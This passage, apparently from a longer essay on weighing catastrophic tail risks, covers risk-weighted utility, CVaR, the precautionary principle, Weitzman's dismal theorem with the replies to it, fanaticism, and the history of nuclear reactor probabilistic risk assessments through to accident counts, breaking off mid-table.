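If r(q) = q, the weighted harm is the ordinary expected harm. A cautious person might instead use r(q) = q², which makes the weighted harm H × (2p − p²).

Squaring makes little difference to the comparison between A and B. The weighted harm is $1.9 million for A and $2.0 million for B, so A's expected harm could rise by only about 5% before B became the better choice. However rare an accident is, squaring at most doubles its weight. To more than double it, r has to rise very steeply near certainty. With r(q) = 1 − √(1 − q), the weighted harm is H × √p, or $3.2 million for A and $100 million for B. Buchak leaves the choice of r to the individual. This suits someone deciding about their own life, but a regulator decides for millions of people with different attitudes to risk, and it isn't clear whose r to use.

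Buchak's theory also conflicts with expected utility over the value of reducing a risk. Under expected utility, a safety measure that lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point is worth the same whether the chance falls from 61% to 60% or from 1% to zero. With r(q) = q², going from 1% to zero is worth about two and a half times as much. A defender of the mean will find this hard to accept, since the measure prevents the disaster in one case out of a hundred either way. Someone who shares her view can answer that certainty has extra value.

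### Limits on the worst outcomes

In finance, the usual approach is to set a limit on some measure of the tail. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any such measure should have, and called a measure *coherent* if it has them all. Restated for harm, they are:

- *Monotonicity*: if one system does at least as much harm as another whatever happens, its measured risk is at least as high.
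- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain, fixed amount of harm raises the measured risk by that amount.
- *Homogeneity*: doubling every possible harm doubles the measured risk.
- *Subadditivity*: the measured risk of two systems together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Quantiles have the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95% quantile is zero. The chance that neither loses is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the 95% quantile for the pair is 100. A bank could therefore meet a quantile limit by having each loan assessed separately, and a company with two hazardous plants could do the same with its plants.

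CVaR, the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes, does not have this fault. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, so CVaR is 4 ÷ 0.05, or 80. For the pair, it consists of a 0.16% chance of losing 200 and a 4.84% chance of losing 100, so CVaR is about 103, well below the 160 obtained by adding the two loans' separate CVaRs.

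However, expected harm is also coherent, so coherence is not a reason to give the tail extra weight. The expected harm is 4 for each loan and 8 for the pair.

The economist Jón Daníelsson and his co-authors observe that banks and their regulators clearly prefer quantiles to CVaR, mainly because quantiles need less data and are easier to check against later outcomes. Failures of subadditivity also matter less in the far tail if it is only moderately heavy. For two independent harms with the same Pareto tail, the chance that their sum exceeds a very high level is about twice the chance for one alone. A far quantile of the sum is therefore about 2^(1/α) times that of one harm, where α is the Pareto exponent. For α = 2 the ratio is 1.4, below the limit of 2 that subadditivity sets. For α = 0.7 it is 2.7, which breaks subadditivity, but CVaR is no better in that case because it is infinite.

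As a rule for choosing, CVaR is an extreme version of Buchak's weighting. It multiplies the probabilities of the worst 5% of outcomes by 20 and gives the rest no weight. Someone who simply minimised CVaR would see no benefit in preventing everyday accidents outside that 5%. It makes more sense to use CVaR as a limit and choose among the systems that pass by their expected costs and benefits. Even then, the result depends on the share of outcomes the limit covers. A limit of $15 million would exclude B if applied to the worst 5% of outcomes, but admit it if applied to the worst 10%.

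### Plans that reverse when news arrives

Suppose a plant has a 10% chance each year of a serious alarm. When the alarm sounds, the operators can shut down, which is certain to cost $50 million, or keep running, with a 20% chance of a $100 million accident. They choose the option with the lower average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes (the CVaR).

At the start of the year, a plan to shut down has a CVaR of $50 million. A plan to keep running has only a 2% chance of leading to the accident, so its CVaR is 0.02 × $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $40 million, and the operators plan to keep running. When the alarm sounds, the chance of the accident rises to 20%. That more than covers the worst 5% of outcomes, so the CVaR of running is now $100 million and the operators shut down. They abandon their plan even though they knew from the start that the alarm might sound and exactly what it would mean.

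Someone who minimises expected harm would plan to keep running and then do so, since the expected cost after the alarm is $20 million, compared with $50 million for a shutdown. Expected utility with growing disutility never leads to a reversed plan of this kind either, but Buchak's theory can. With r(q) = q² and an accident costing $200 million, the operators would again plan to run and then shut down. People who know they would reverse their plan may even pay to avoid the news.

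One remedy is to commit to the plan beforehand. Another is to work backwards from the end of the problem, first determining what the operators would do after the alarm. They would then plan a shutdown from the start and accept the higher CVaR of $50 million. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) treats risk over several periods, with new information arriving along the way, and presents special cases that analysts can compute recursively. The objection is therefore serious against applying a one-period rule afresh at each step, but weaker against tail measures in general.

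### Refusing to gamble with ruin

All these rules allow a large enough benefit to justify some chance of catastrophe. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues reject that trade when the harm is ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed. A gambler who goes broke can't keep playing to win the money back, and a society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin will probably be ruined eventually. If it accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance from each of 1,000 technologies, its chance of surviving them all would be about 37%.

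This is a good reason to add up risks across many decisions, but an expected-harm calculation can do that too. The distinctive part is the refusal to make any trade-offs, and Phillips-Robins gives several reasons against it. He considers *maximin*, a strict form of precaution that chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Suppose a new heart drug will most likely save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a severe long-term danger to millions. Under maximin, the regulator must reject the drug. In a pandemic, maximin gives no guidance, because no policy removes the worst case entirely.

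Phillips-Robins points out that not acting can also have a catastrophic tail. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, and artificial intelligence might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. A rule that forbids any chance of catastrophe would forbid both doing the pathogen research and banning it.

Taleb and colleagues can answer the drug example, because the drug's side effects would not spread from person to person. Confining their rule to systemic ruin excludes many such cases, but someone must still judge which technologies qualify. Their main example is genetically modified crops, while they leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because its accidents stay local. Weitzman reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the crops, arguing that natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations, so an engineered crop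 is unlikely to outcompete wild plants. Resolving the disagreement requires estimating how likely ruin is, which is the kind of estimate the precautionary rule was meant to avoid.

Some defenders of precaution say that such risks have no probabilities to estimate. Phillips-Robins replies that any choice, even doing nothing, involves an implicit bet. But we can infer little about the probability from the choice. Someone who approves a technology worth $1 billion despite a possible $1 trillion disaster acts as if the disaster's probability were below 1 in 1,000, which could mean 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million.

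### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman argued that ordinary expected utility can give the tail overwhelming weight without a special rule. In his theorem, C is the ratio of consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, to consumption today. He uses the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved.

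Let Y be the logarithm of C. The amount of consumption people would give up today for one sure unit in the future is proportional to the average of exp(−ηY). If Y has a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, then exp(−ηY) is lognormal, and its average is finite and equals exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But nobody knows s. The analyst has to infer it from n observations and some prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman calls k. Averaging over all the values that s might have means mixing narrow bell curves with wide ones. The mixture is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails. Far out, its density falls only as |Y|^−(n+k). For very low consumption, the average therefore adds up terms of the form

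exp(η|Y|) × |Y|^−(n+k)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite however large n is. More data does not solve this, because no finite record contains enough extreme events to determine the tail.

Whether the infinity matters in practice depends on where the product starts to grow, which is at about |Y| = (n + k)/η. With η = 2 and n + k = 100, that happens once consumption has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's, a level with no practical meaning. If n + k is only 6, it happens at about 5% of today's consumption, which a real catastrophe might reach. This fits Weitzman's own view that the theorem matters most where little is known, which he thinks is true of climate change but not of asteroid impacts.

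Weitzman also doesn't rely on an infinite average. He sets a floor on consumption, below which civilisation ends, and ties it to the value society places on its own survival. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. His theorem is that the average grows without limit as this value rises, however many observations there are.

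He gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With η = 2 and a survival value of 1,000, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it. The chance of catastrophe lowers expected utility by 0.005 × 1,000, or 5 units. On Weitzman's scale, cutting consumption from 1 to C lowers utility by 1/C − 1 units, which equals 5 when C is one sixth. With a survival value of 100, the same formula gives 33%. The recommended sacrifice therefore depends heavily on the survival value, which Weitzman says nobody knows well.

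Weitzman calls the result a "generalized precautionary principle", but he wants to keep cost-benefit analysis. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who leaves out the tail, and would judge each application case by case. In a follow-up article (Weitzman, 2011), he wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

### The replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Two other climate economists questioned the theorem's assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), a discussion draft, shows that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption behaves like C^k, where k here describes the tail and a lower k means a heavier one. Multiplying by the value of an extra unit, C^(−η), gives C^(k−η), and the area under that curve near zero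 is finite only if η is less than k + 1. The theorem therefore requires strong risk aversion (η of at least k + 1) as well as a heavy tail, and the value of an extra unit must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus finds it unrealistic to assume that a society places unlimited value on avoiding catastrophe. Such a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth were 10⁻²⁰. Real societies accept tiny chances of catastrophe when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

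He also looked for evidence on the tail in ice-core records going back 400,000 years, from which he derived an upper bound of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The records can give only an upper bound because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, which exaggerates the gas's apparent effect on temperature. Weitzman had anticipated this point and answered that even if physics limits the warming, the damage from extreme warming remains almost unbounded for practical purposes.

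To study economic disasters, Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. His estimates of the Pareto exponent run from about 2.3 to 4.5, and he concludes that with k = 3, the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. That threshold may be too high. If 3 is the exponent of the exceedance curve for 1/C, then k is only 2, and η needs to be only 3. The average is still finite at the usual η of 2. But the data come from single countries that could trade with the rest of the world and get help from it, so they provide little evidence about a collapse everywhere at once.

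Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, concentrates on the value of an extra unit of consumption. Zero consumption usually means death, he writes, so an extra unit should be worth a great deal, but "very large" is not infinite. He compares two distributions of warming that both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The thin-tailed one, an exponential distribution, gives a 0.67% chance of exceeding 10°C, and the heavy-tailed one, a Pareto distribution, gives 4.1%. In his model, 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. With η = 2 and no cap, the average value of an extra unit is 13 times today's for the thin tail and infinite for the heavy tail. Once the value stops rising at some level of loss, both averages are finite. His formulas give these results:

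| Loss of consumption at which the value stops rising | Average value, thin tail | Average value, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 13 | infinite |

The first row supports Pindyck's claim that a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. The lower rows support Weitzman. He puts the floor at about a 99% loss if society values its survival at 100 times yearly consumption, and at about a 99.9% loss if it values survival at 1,000 times. Between those two losses, the heavy-tailed average rises almost fivefold while the thin-tailed one barely changes. The cap removes the infinity, as Pindyck argues, but the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the cap, as Weitzman warned.

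Nordhaus also points out that the theorem gives an expected loss but includes no policy. If no available measure could prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every option and drop out of the comparison. A heavy tail therefore matters to a decision only if the decision changes the tail, which is true well beyond climate change. The published version of his article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

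### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates a choice. Choosing by the plain mean has this problem as much as any tail-weighted rule does. Phillips-Robins describes a policymaker who can fund either an air pollution programme that will very probably save a few thousand lives or research with a minute chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the research has the higher expected value at almost any probability above zero.

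Simply rejecting such conclusions creates a problem. Phillips-Robins asks the reader to compare saving one life for certain with a 99.999% chance of saving a million. The second is clearly better. If the chance is multiplied by 0.99999 again and the number of lives is raised enormously, the new option again seems better. After a million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who refuses that final gamble has to name a step at which a tiny loss of probability outweighed a vast gain in lives.

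An upper limit on how bad an outcome can be gives a principled place to stop, as Pindyck's cap does for consumption. But once a disaster is close to the limit, another million deaths add almost nothing to its badness. This conflicts with the principle that every death counts the same, which critics used to argue against giving large disasters extra weight. Anyone who uses a limit to avoid fanaticism has to give up that principle for some disasters.

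Putting a finite value on survival rules out the most absurd cases. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction. At that price, removing a 1 in a million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, while removing a chance of 10⁻²⁰ is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. Deflecting Nordhaus's asteroid for $10 trillion would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 60. But other estimates of the cost are far higher, and the threshold falls in proportion.

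Another defence is that the probability assigned to a claim should fall as its stakes rise. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to reflect an error in the evaluation than a claim that it will save ten. Phillips-Robins notes that in some Bayesian models the probability falls so fast that a larger claimed benefit lowers the expected value. This defence works against extravagant claims with little evidence behind them, but it is less persuasive when the mechanism is well understood, as with nuclear war.

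His own proposal for amending the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis keeps cost-benefit analysis and rejects the precautionary principle. Because heavy tails and fanaticism can both distort the numbers, agencies would also have to justify the result convincingly in words whenever it relied heavily on small probabilities of enormous costs or benefits. He also wants agencies to stop ignoring risks merely because they fall below an arbitrary probability threshold. The proposal does not settle how far the written justification may override the numbers, so two agencies with the same figures could reach opposite decisions. But each would have to publish its reasons, and outsiders could challenge them.

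### Which objections apply to reporting

An evaluator can publish a CVaR figure without committing anyone to minimise it. Someone who counts every death equally objects to the exponent of 1.2, but not to publishing the distribution. Plan reversals are likewise a problem only for people who make decisions using CVaR or weights such as Buchak's.

The tail risk of not using a system also matters for reporting. An evaluator who publishes a distribution of harm only for using the system may make inaction look safer than it is. The evaluator can fix this by also publishing a distribution for the most likely alternative.

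Tiny probabilities complicate both weighting and reporting because the far end of a published curve may be based on almost no evidence. Nordhaus's draft suggests a practical check, using the example of how far from a fault to allow building. An analyst first ignores earthquakes with a yearly chance below 1%, then repeats the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the analyst can leave out rarer earthquakes with little effect on the recommendation. If the distance keeps growing, the recommendation depends on earthquakes whose frequency nobody has measured, and whoever sets the building code needs to know that even if they only want to minimise expected harm.

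## What reactor risk studies calculated

Reactor engineers had to estimate the risk of large accidents before they had any record of them. When the first major American study came out in 1957, the country had no commercial nuclear power plants in operation. By 1975 it had about 50, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. Engineers therefore calculated the frequency of large accidents from the failures of pumps, valves and people, which are common enough to count.

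### From the worst accident to the whole range

The 1957 study, known as WASH-740, estimated a worst case. Congress was considering a law under which the government would help compensate the public after an accident, and it wanted an upper limit on the damage. Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed the worst weather, no containment building around the reactor and the escape of half the core, and estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in damage. A revision in 1964–65, for the larger reactors that companies were then designing, raised the estimate to 45,000 deaths.

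WASH-740 put the probability of such an accident between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Expected deaths could therefore be anywhere from one every 30 reactor-years to one every 300,000. A worst-case estimate with such an uncertain probability may help set the size of a compensation fund, but it can't show which of two designs is safer.

Frank Farmer, a British nuclear regulator, proposed in 1967 to judge the whole spectrum of accidents, because a milder accident can matter more than the worst one if it is much more likely. He plotted the frequency of each release against its size, both on logarithmic scales, and drew a line separating acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. An accident with twice the consequences had to be at most about half as frequent.

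The slope of such a line determines how much weight the tail gets. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so every accident on the line contributes the same expected harm. A steeper line requires large accidents to be rarer than expected harm alone would justify. If each accident is compared with the line separately, a plant with a hundred different accidents just below the line would pass, whatever the slope. Comparing the plant's exceedance curve with the line closes this loophole, because the curve adds the accidents' frequencies together.

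### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

To use a line like Farmer's, an engineer needs frequencies for accidents that have never happened. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates them by starting from an *initiating event*, such as a power cut or a broken pipe. An *event tree* traces the possible consequences, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. For each system, a *fault tree* works backwards from the system's failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. With data on valves and pumps, analysts can then estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if it never has.

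In a simple example with invented numbers, a plant loses outside power once in ten years. The reactor shuts down, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so at least one of two emergency cooling systems has to start. Each fails about once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

The two cooling systems' failures may not be independent. A flood could reach both systems, or a technician could make the same mistake on each. Suppose the best guess is that some shared cause disables both systems in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. That adds 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which doubles the total. A third cooling system would cut the risk from independent failures a hundredfold but would not reduce the risk from a shared cause that disables all three.

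The failure rates are themselves uncertain. Suppose each has a lognormal distribution with the best guess as its median. The 95th percentile is 3 in 100 for each cooling system and, because shared causes are rare and hard to study, 1 in 1,000 for the shared cause. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution. If it draws 0.02 and 0.008 for the two systems and 0.0003 for the shared cause, core damage has a frequency of 0.1 × (0.02 × 0.008 + 0.0003), or 4.6 in 100,000 a year. The computer records that result and repeats the draw many thousands of times. The sorted results approach this distribution:

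| Core damage frequency | Shared cause left out | Shared cause included |
|---|---|---|
| Median, per 100,000 years | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Mean, per 100,000 years | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 95th percentile, per 100,000 years | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| Chance that the true frequency is above 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| Chance that it is above 1 in 5,000 a year | 0.08% | 2.0% |

Leaving out the shared cause, which amounts to assuming that the cooling systems fail independently, lowers the median frequency by a factor of 2.6. It lowers the tail much more, cutting the chance of a frequency above 1 in 10,000 by a factor of 10 and the chance of one above 1 in 5,000 by a factor of more than 25. This is because, without a shared cause, the frequency can be that high only if the cooling systems are much less reliable than the analysts think. If there is a shared cause, the frequency can also be that high because the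 analysts badly underestimated that cause alone.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first full-scale use of the method. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of 60 for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running in the United States by about 1980.

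One of their accident sequences at Surry resembles the invented case. The plant loses outside power about 0.2 times a year. The chance that the backup system for removing heat then fails is 1.5 in 10,000, nearly four times what it would be with outside power available. Much of the difference arises because the system's electric pumps share a dependence on emergency diesel generators, and one generator could supply only one of two neighbouring reactors at a time. The chance that nobody restores outside power within about an hour is 0.2. Multiplying the three numbers gives 6 core melts per million reactor-years. If the team had used the failure rate with outside power available, they would have got 1.6.

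Adding up all the sequences gave a core melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. To estimate the harm, the team combined the possible releases with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations. The result was an exceedance curve for deaths soon after the accident:

| Early deaths | Probability per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
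| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest accident calculated) | 1 in a billion |

The later study's largest death toll is close to the 3,400 in WASH-740. The later study improved on WASH-740 by estimating the frequency of an accident that severe and by including less severe accidents.

According to the summary, the most likely result of a core melt was less than one death. Joining the published points with straight lines on logarithmic scales gives a mean that is not much higher, roughly one early death per melt. But nearly all of that mean comes from rare accidents. Of the accidents that kill at least 10 people, the 30% that kill 100 or more account for about 85% of the expected deaths, and the 3% that kill 1,000 or more account for over a third.

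The choice of which deaths to count made an even bigger difference. The curves that the summary compared with plane crashes and dam failures left out deaths from cancer in later decades. For an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the study calculated fewer than 10 early deaths but about 170 fatal cancers a year, or several thousand over a few decades. The team also published the cancer figures, and argued that nobody would be able to detect the increase because about 17,000 people a year in the exposed population would die of cancer anyway. That is true, but the accident's expected harm should still include deaths that nobody can trace to it.

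The team also published error bounds of a factor of 5 either way on the probabilities and a factor of 4 either way on the number of deaths. The true probability of an accident listed at 1 in 10 million might therefore be as high as 1 in 2 million or as low as 1 in 50 million. These bounds are a rough version of the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick later described.

### The Lewis review

After members of Congress complained about the study, especially its summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven specialists, including past critics and past defenders, to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds were too narrow, but could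 not say by how much.

In a shared-cause calculation, Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three failed independently, the probability would be 1 in a trillion, which the team used as a lower bound. For an upper bound, they assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives 1 in a million. They then assumed a lognormal distribution with the two bounds placed symmetrically and used its median, the square root of the product of the bounds, which is 1 in a billion.

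Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing showed that the true value lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. With a normal distribution, the same evidence about control rods would have given a middle value of about 1 in 2 million, the ordinary average of the bounds, which is 500 times the logarithmic midpoint.

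Operating experience also suggested that shutdown systems fail more often than the Reactor Safety Study had calculated. During a test at a German reactor of American design, the shutdown system did not work. The commission's staff used that one failure in 659 reactor-years, with some assumptions about how often operators test and need the system, to estimate a failure rate per demand four to five times the study's. This estimate rests on very little data, though more than the square-root method used.

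The reviewers also found errors that made the estimates too high. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the releases, the team had moved 10% of the probability of each class of release into the next larger class and 10% into the next smaller. This raised the estimated risk because the addition made up nearly all of the total in classes that had almost no probability of their own. The team had also been unable to give full credit to operators who improvise during an accident. The reviewers saw no way to weigh these overestimates against the shared causes and missing accidents that made the estimates too low.

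They were less worried that the study reported medians where many readers expected means, since anyone who knows the distribution can convert one to the other. But the conversion depends on the width of the distribution, which they distrusted. If the study's upper bound of 3 in 10,000 is the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 20,000, the mean is about 1 in 11,000. If the 95th percentile should have been 20 times the median instead of 6, the mean is about 1 in 3,800.

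Defenders of the study accepted part of this criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the Lewis review with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American power companies. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4, and that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The firm was not neutral, since it had helped to analyse data for the original study, but it agreed with the critics that the error bars were too narrow. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

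In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review's findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis of a regulatory decision. Anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to state how uncertain the estimates were.

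Comparisons between designs can be more reliable than estimates of total risk because some errors affect both designs equally. If an analyst has overestimated the reliability of diesel generators by a factor of three, the risk estimates for two designs that depend equally on those generators are wrong by about the same factor, and their ranking does not change. The error does not cancel when someone compares the total risk with the risk of a plane crash. A comparison between designs is still unreliable if the analyst has missed a shared cause of failure in one of them.

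### Five plants in 1990

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeated the exercise with better methods in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150. It covers Surry and Peach Bottom again, and adds Grand Gulf, Sequoyah and Zion. Where the analysts had too little data, they used probability distributions from panels of experts, so some inputs may be affected by the overconfidence that researchers have found in expert judgements elsewhere. For each plant, the report gives a distribution of core damage frequency, with its mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The 95th percentile is between 10 and 100 times the 5th.

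Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, shows why a single value would mislead. According to the report's third part, *Perspectives and Uses*, the plant's median core damage frequency is about 1 in a million per reactor-year, but the 95th percentile is above 1 in 100,000. A lognormal distribution with a median of exactly 1 in a million and a 95th percentile of exactly 1 in 100,000 would look like this:

| Point in the distribution | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
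|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 in 10 million |
| Median | 1 in a million |
| Mean | about 1 in 375,000 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 100,000 |

The table approximates Grand Gulf's distribution and leaves out anything its analysts did not model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises caution about any calculated frequency below 1 in 100,000, because at that level the accidents left out of the analysis may matter as much as those included. The Grand Gulf figures also cover only accidents that begin inside the plant. Separate calculations cover earthquakes and fires, but only for Surry and Peach Bottom.

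Distributions also help analysts compare plants. Analysts can be fairly confident that Grand Gulf's core damage frequency is lower than Surry's or Sequoyah's, because most of its distribution lies below theirs. The distributions for Surry and Sequoyah overlap too much to rank those two plants with confidence. The five means alone would give a ranking of all the plants, but would not show which differences are meaningful.

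The medians for Surry and Peach Bottom are lower than in the Reactor Safety Study, partly because the owners had improved the plants and partly because the models had changed. In 1975, accidents that begin with a loss of cooling water dominated the risk at Surry. By 1990, the largest contributor there was *station blackout*, the loss of both outside power and the plant's own emergency generators. Surry's two reactors could by then share cooling water and pumps, which made a leak in either one less dangerous.

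The earlier study had also underestimated how often small leaks occur. Between the two studies, engineers discovered that the seals of the main cooling pumps could fail, and including these failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. Rasmussen's team had calculated a total of about 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, about 2 of them from the smallest class of leaks. Ten times as many leaks, with all else unchanged, would have raised the total to about 23. This calculation is rough, because a failed seal doesn't behave exactly like a broken pipe, but it suggests that this one omission made the best estimate too low by a factor of four or five. The published upper bound of 30 per 100,000 would still have covered the higher total, so a reader in 1975 who looked at the bound as well as the best estimate would have been much better prepared for the discovery.

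Owners can act on a PRA without trusting its estimate of total risk. At Surry, Rasmussen's team found that only two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of a pipe built for much lower pressure. One valve could fail unnoticed, and if the second then failed, radioactive material could escape past the containment building. The team calculated that testing the valves separately each month would make this accident about 20 times less likely. By the time of the Lewis review, the reactors with this weakness had dealt with it.

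### Accidents missing from the model

Rasmussen's team had a reasonable argument that they had missed nothing important. A large release requires melted fuel, fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes, and engineers know the physical ways in which that can happen. By working backwards from melted fuel, the team could be fairly sure of having identified the general types of accident, but not every cause of each type. They had listed leaks of cooling water but had not included pump seal failure as a cause, so their estimate of how often such leaks happen was wrong.

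The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability. It considered and dismissed some other events, including tsunamis at coastal plants, because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that plant risk assessments consider only damage to the reactor core and ignore the used fuel stored in pools nearby. The Reactor Safety Study did look at used fuel, and judged accidental releases from it to be unlikely and small, so the objection applies more strongly to studies that calculate only core damage frequency.

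For some rare failures, analysts can at least use a model to calculate how wrong an input would have to be before it mattered, though only if the model already includes the failure. Rasmussen's team put the chance that the steel vessel around the core would burst at 1 in 10 million per year. The reviewers singled out vessel failure as a case where experts had no experience on which to base their judgement. But the vessel would have to be about 100 times more likely to burst than estimated before it contributed noticeably to the risk of a core melt.

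Lewis and colleagues disagreed about how much risk the study could have missed. Some pointed out that in the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence large enough to double or triple the total, and concluded that missing accidents would raise it by a small multiple at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. That limit was loose because, even after 300 reactor-years without a core melt in the largest commercial reactors, the true frequency could still have been as high as 1 in 100 per reactor-year, about 200 times the calculated figure.

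Kaplan and Garrick replied that the list of accidents would be just as incomplete for whatever society built instead of a reactor, and their reply applies here too. The Lewis review itself recommended that the government commission risk assessments of other ways to generate electricity.

The reply doesn't show that accidents missing from the analysis matter equally for every alternative. How much they matter depends partly on experience, because a long enough record without a major accident limits the likely rate even of accidents nobody has thought of. It also depends on how much damage the worst accident could do, and an accident at a wind farm couldn't force a city to evacuate.

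The Reactor Safety Study took many of its figures for fires, plane crashes and hurricanes from historical records, which include accidents from causes that nobody had foreseen. Its figures for reactors came from a model, which included only the causes that the analysts had foreseen or at least allowed for. This difference weakens the summary's comparison, which reported that other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear ones to kill large numbers of people. A fairer comparison would have added an allowance for unforeseen causes to the nuclear figures alone.

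## What the record of nuclear accidents shows

When the Reactor Safety Study estimated a rate of one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, there was almost no operating experience to compare with it. By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and several cores had melted. That is enough to test the calculations, although the result depends on which accidents and reactors one counts.

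### Counting the accidents

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) counts only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. It lists eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). A longer list, by Thomas Cochran and Matthew McKinzie, has 25 cases of core damage because it includes experimental reactors.

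The table gives several ways of counting. The intervals assume that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, and they are wide because there are few accidents.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 970 to 1 in 4,400 |
| Core damage, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 6,900 |
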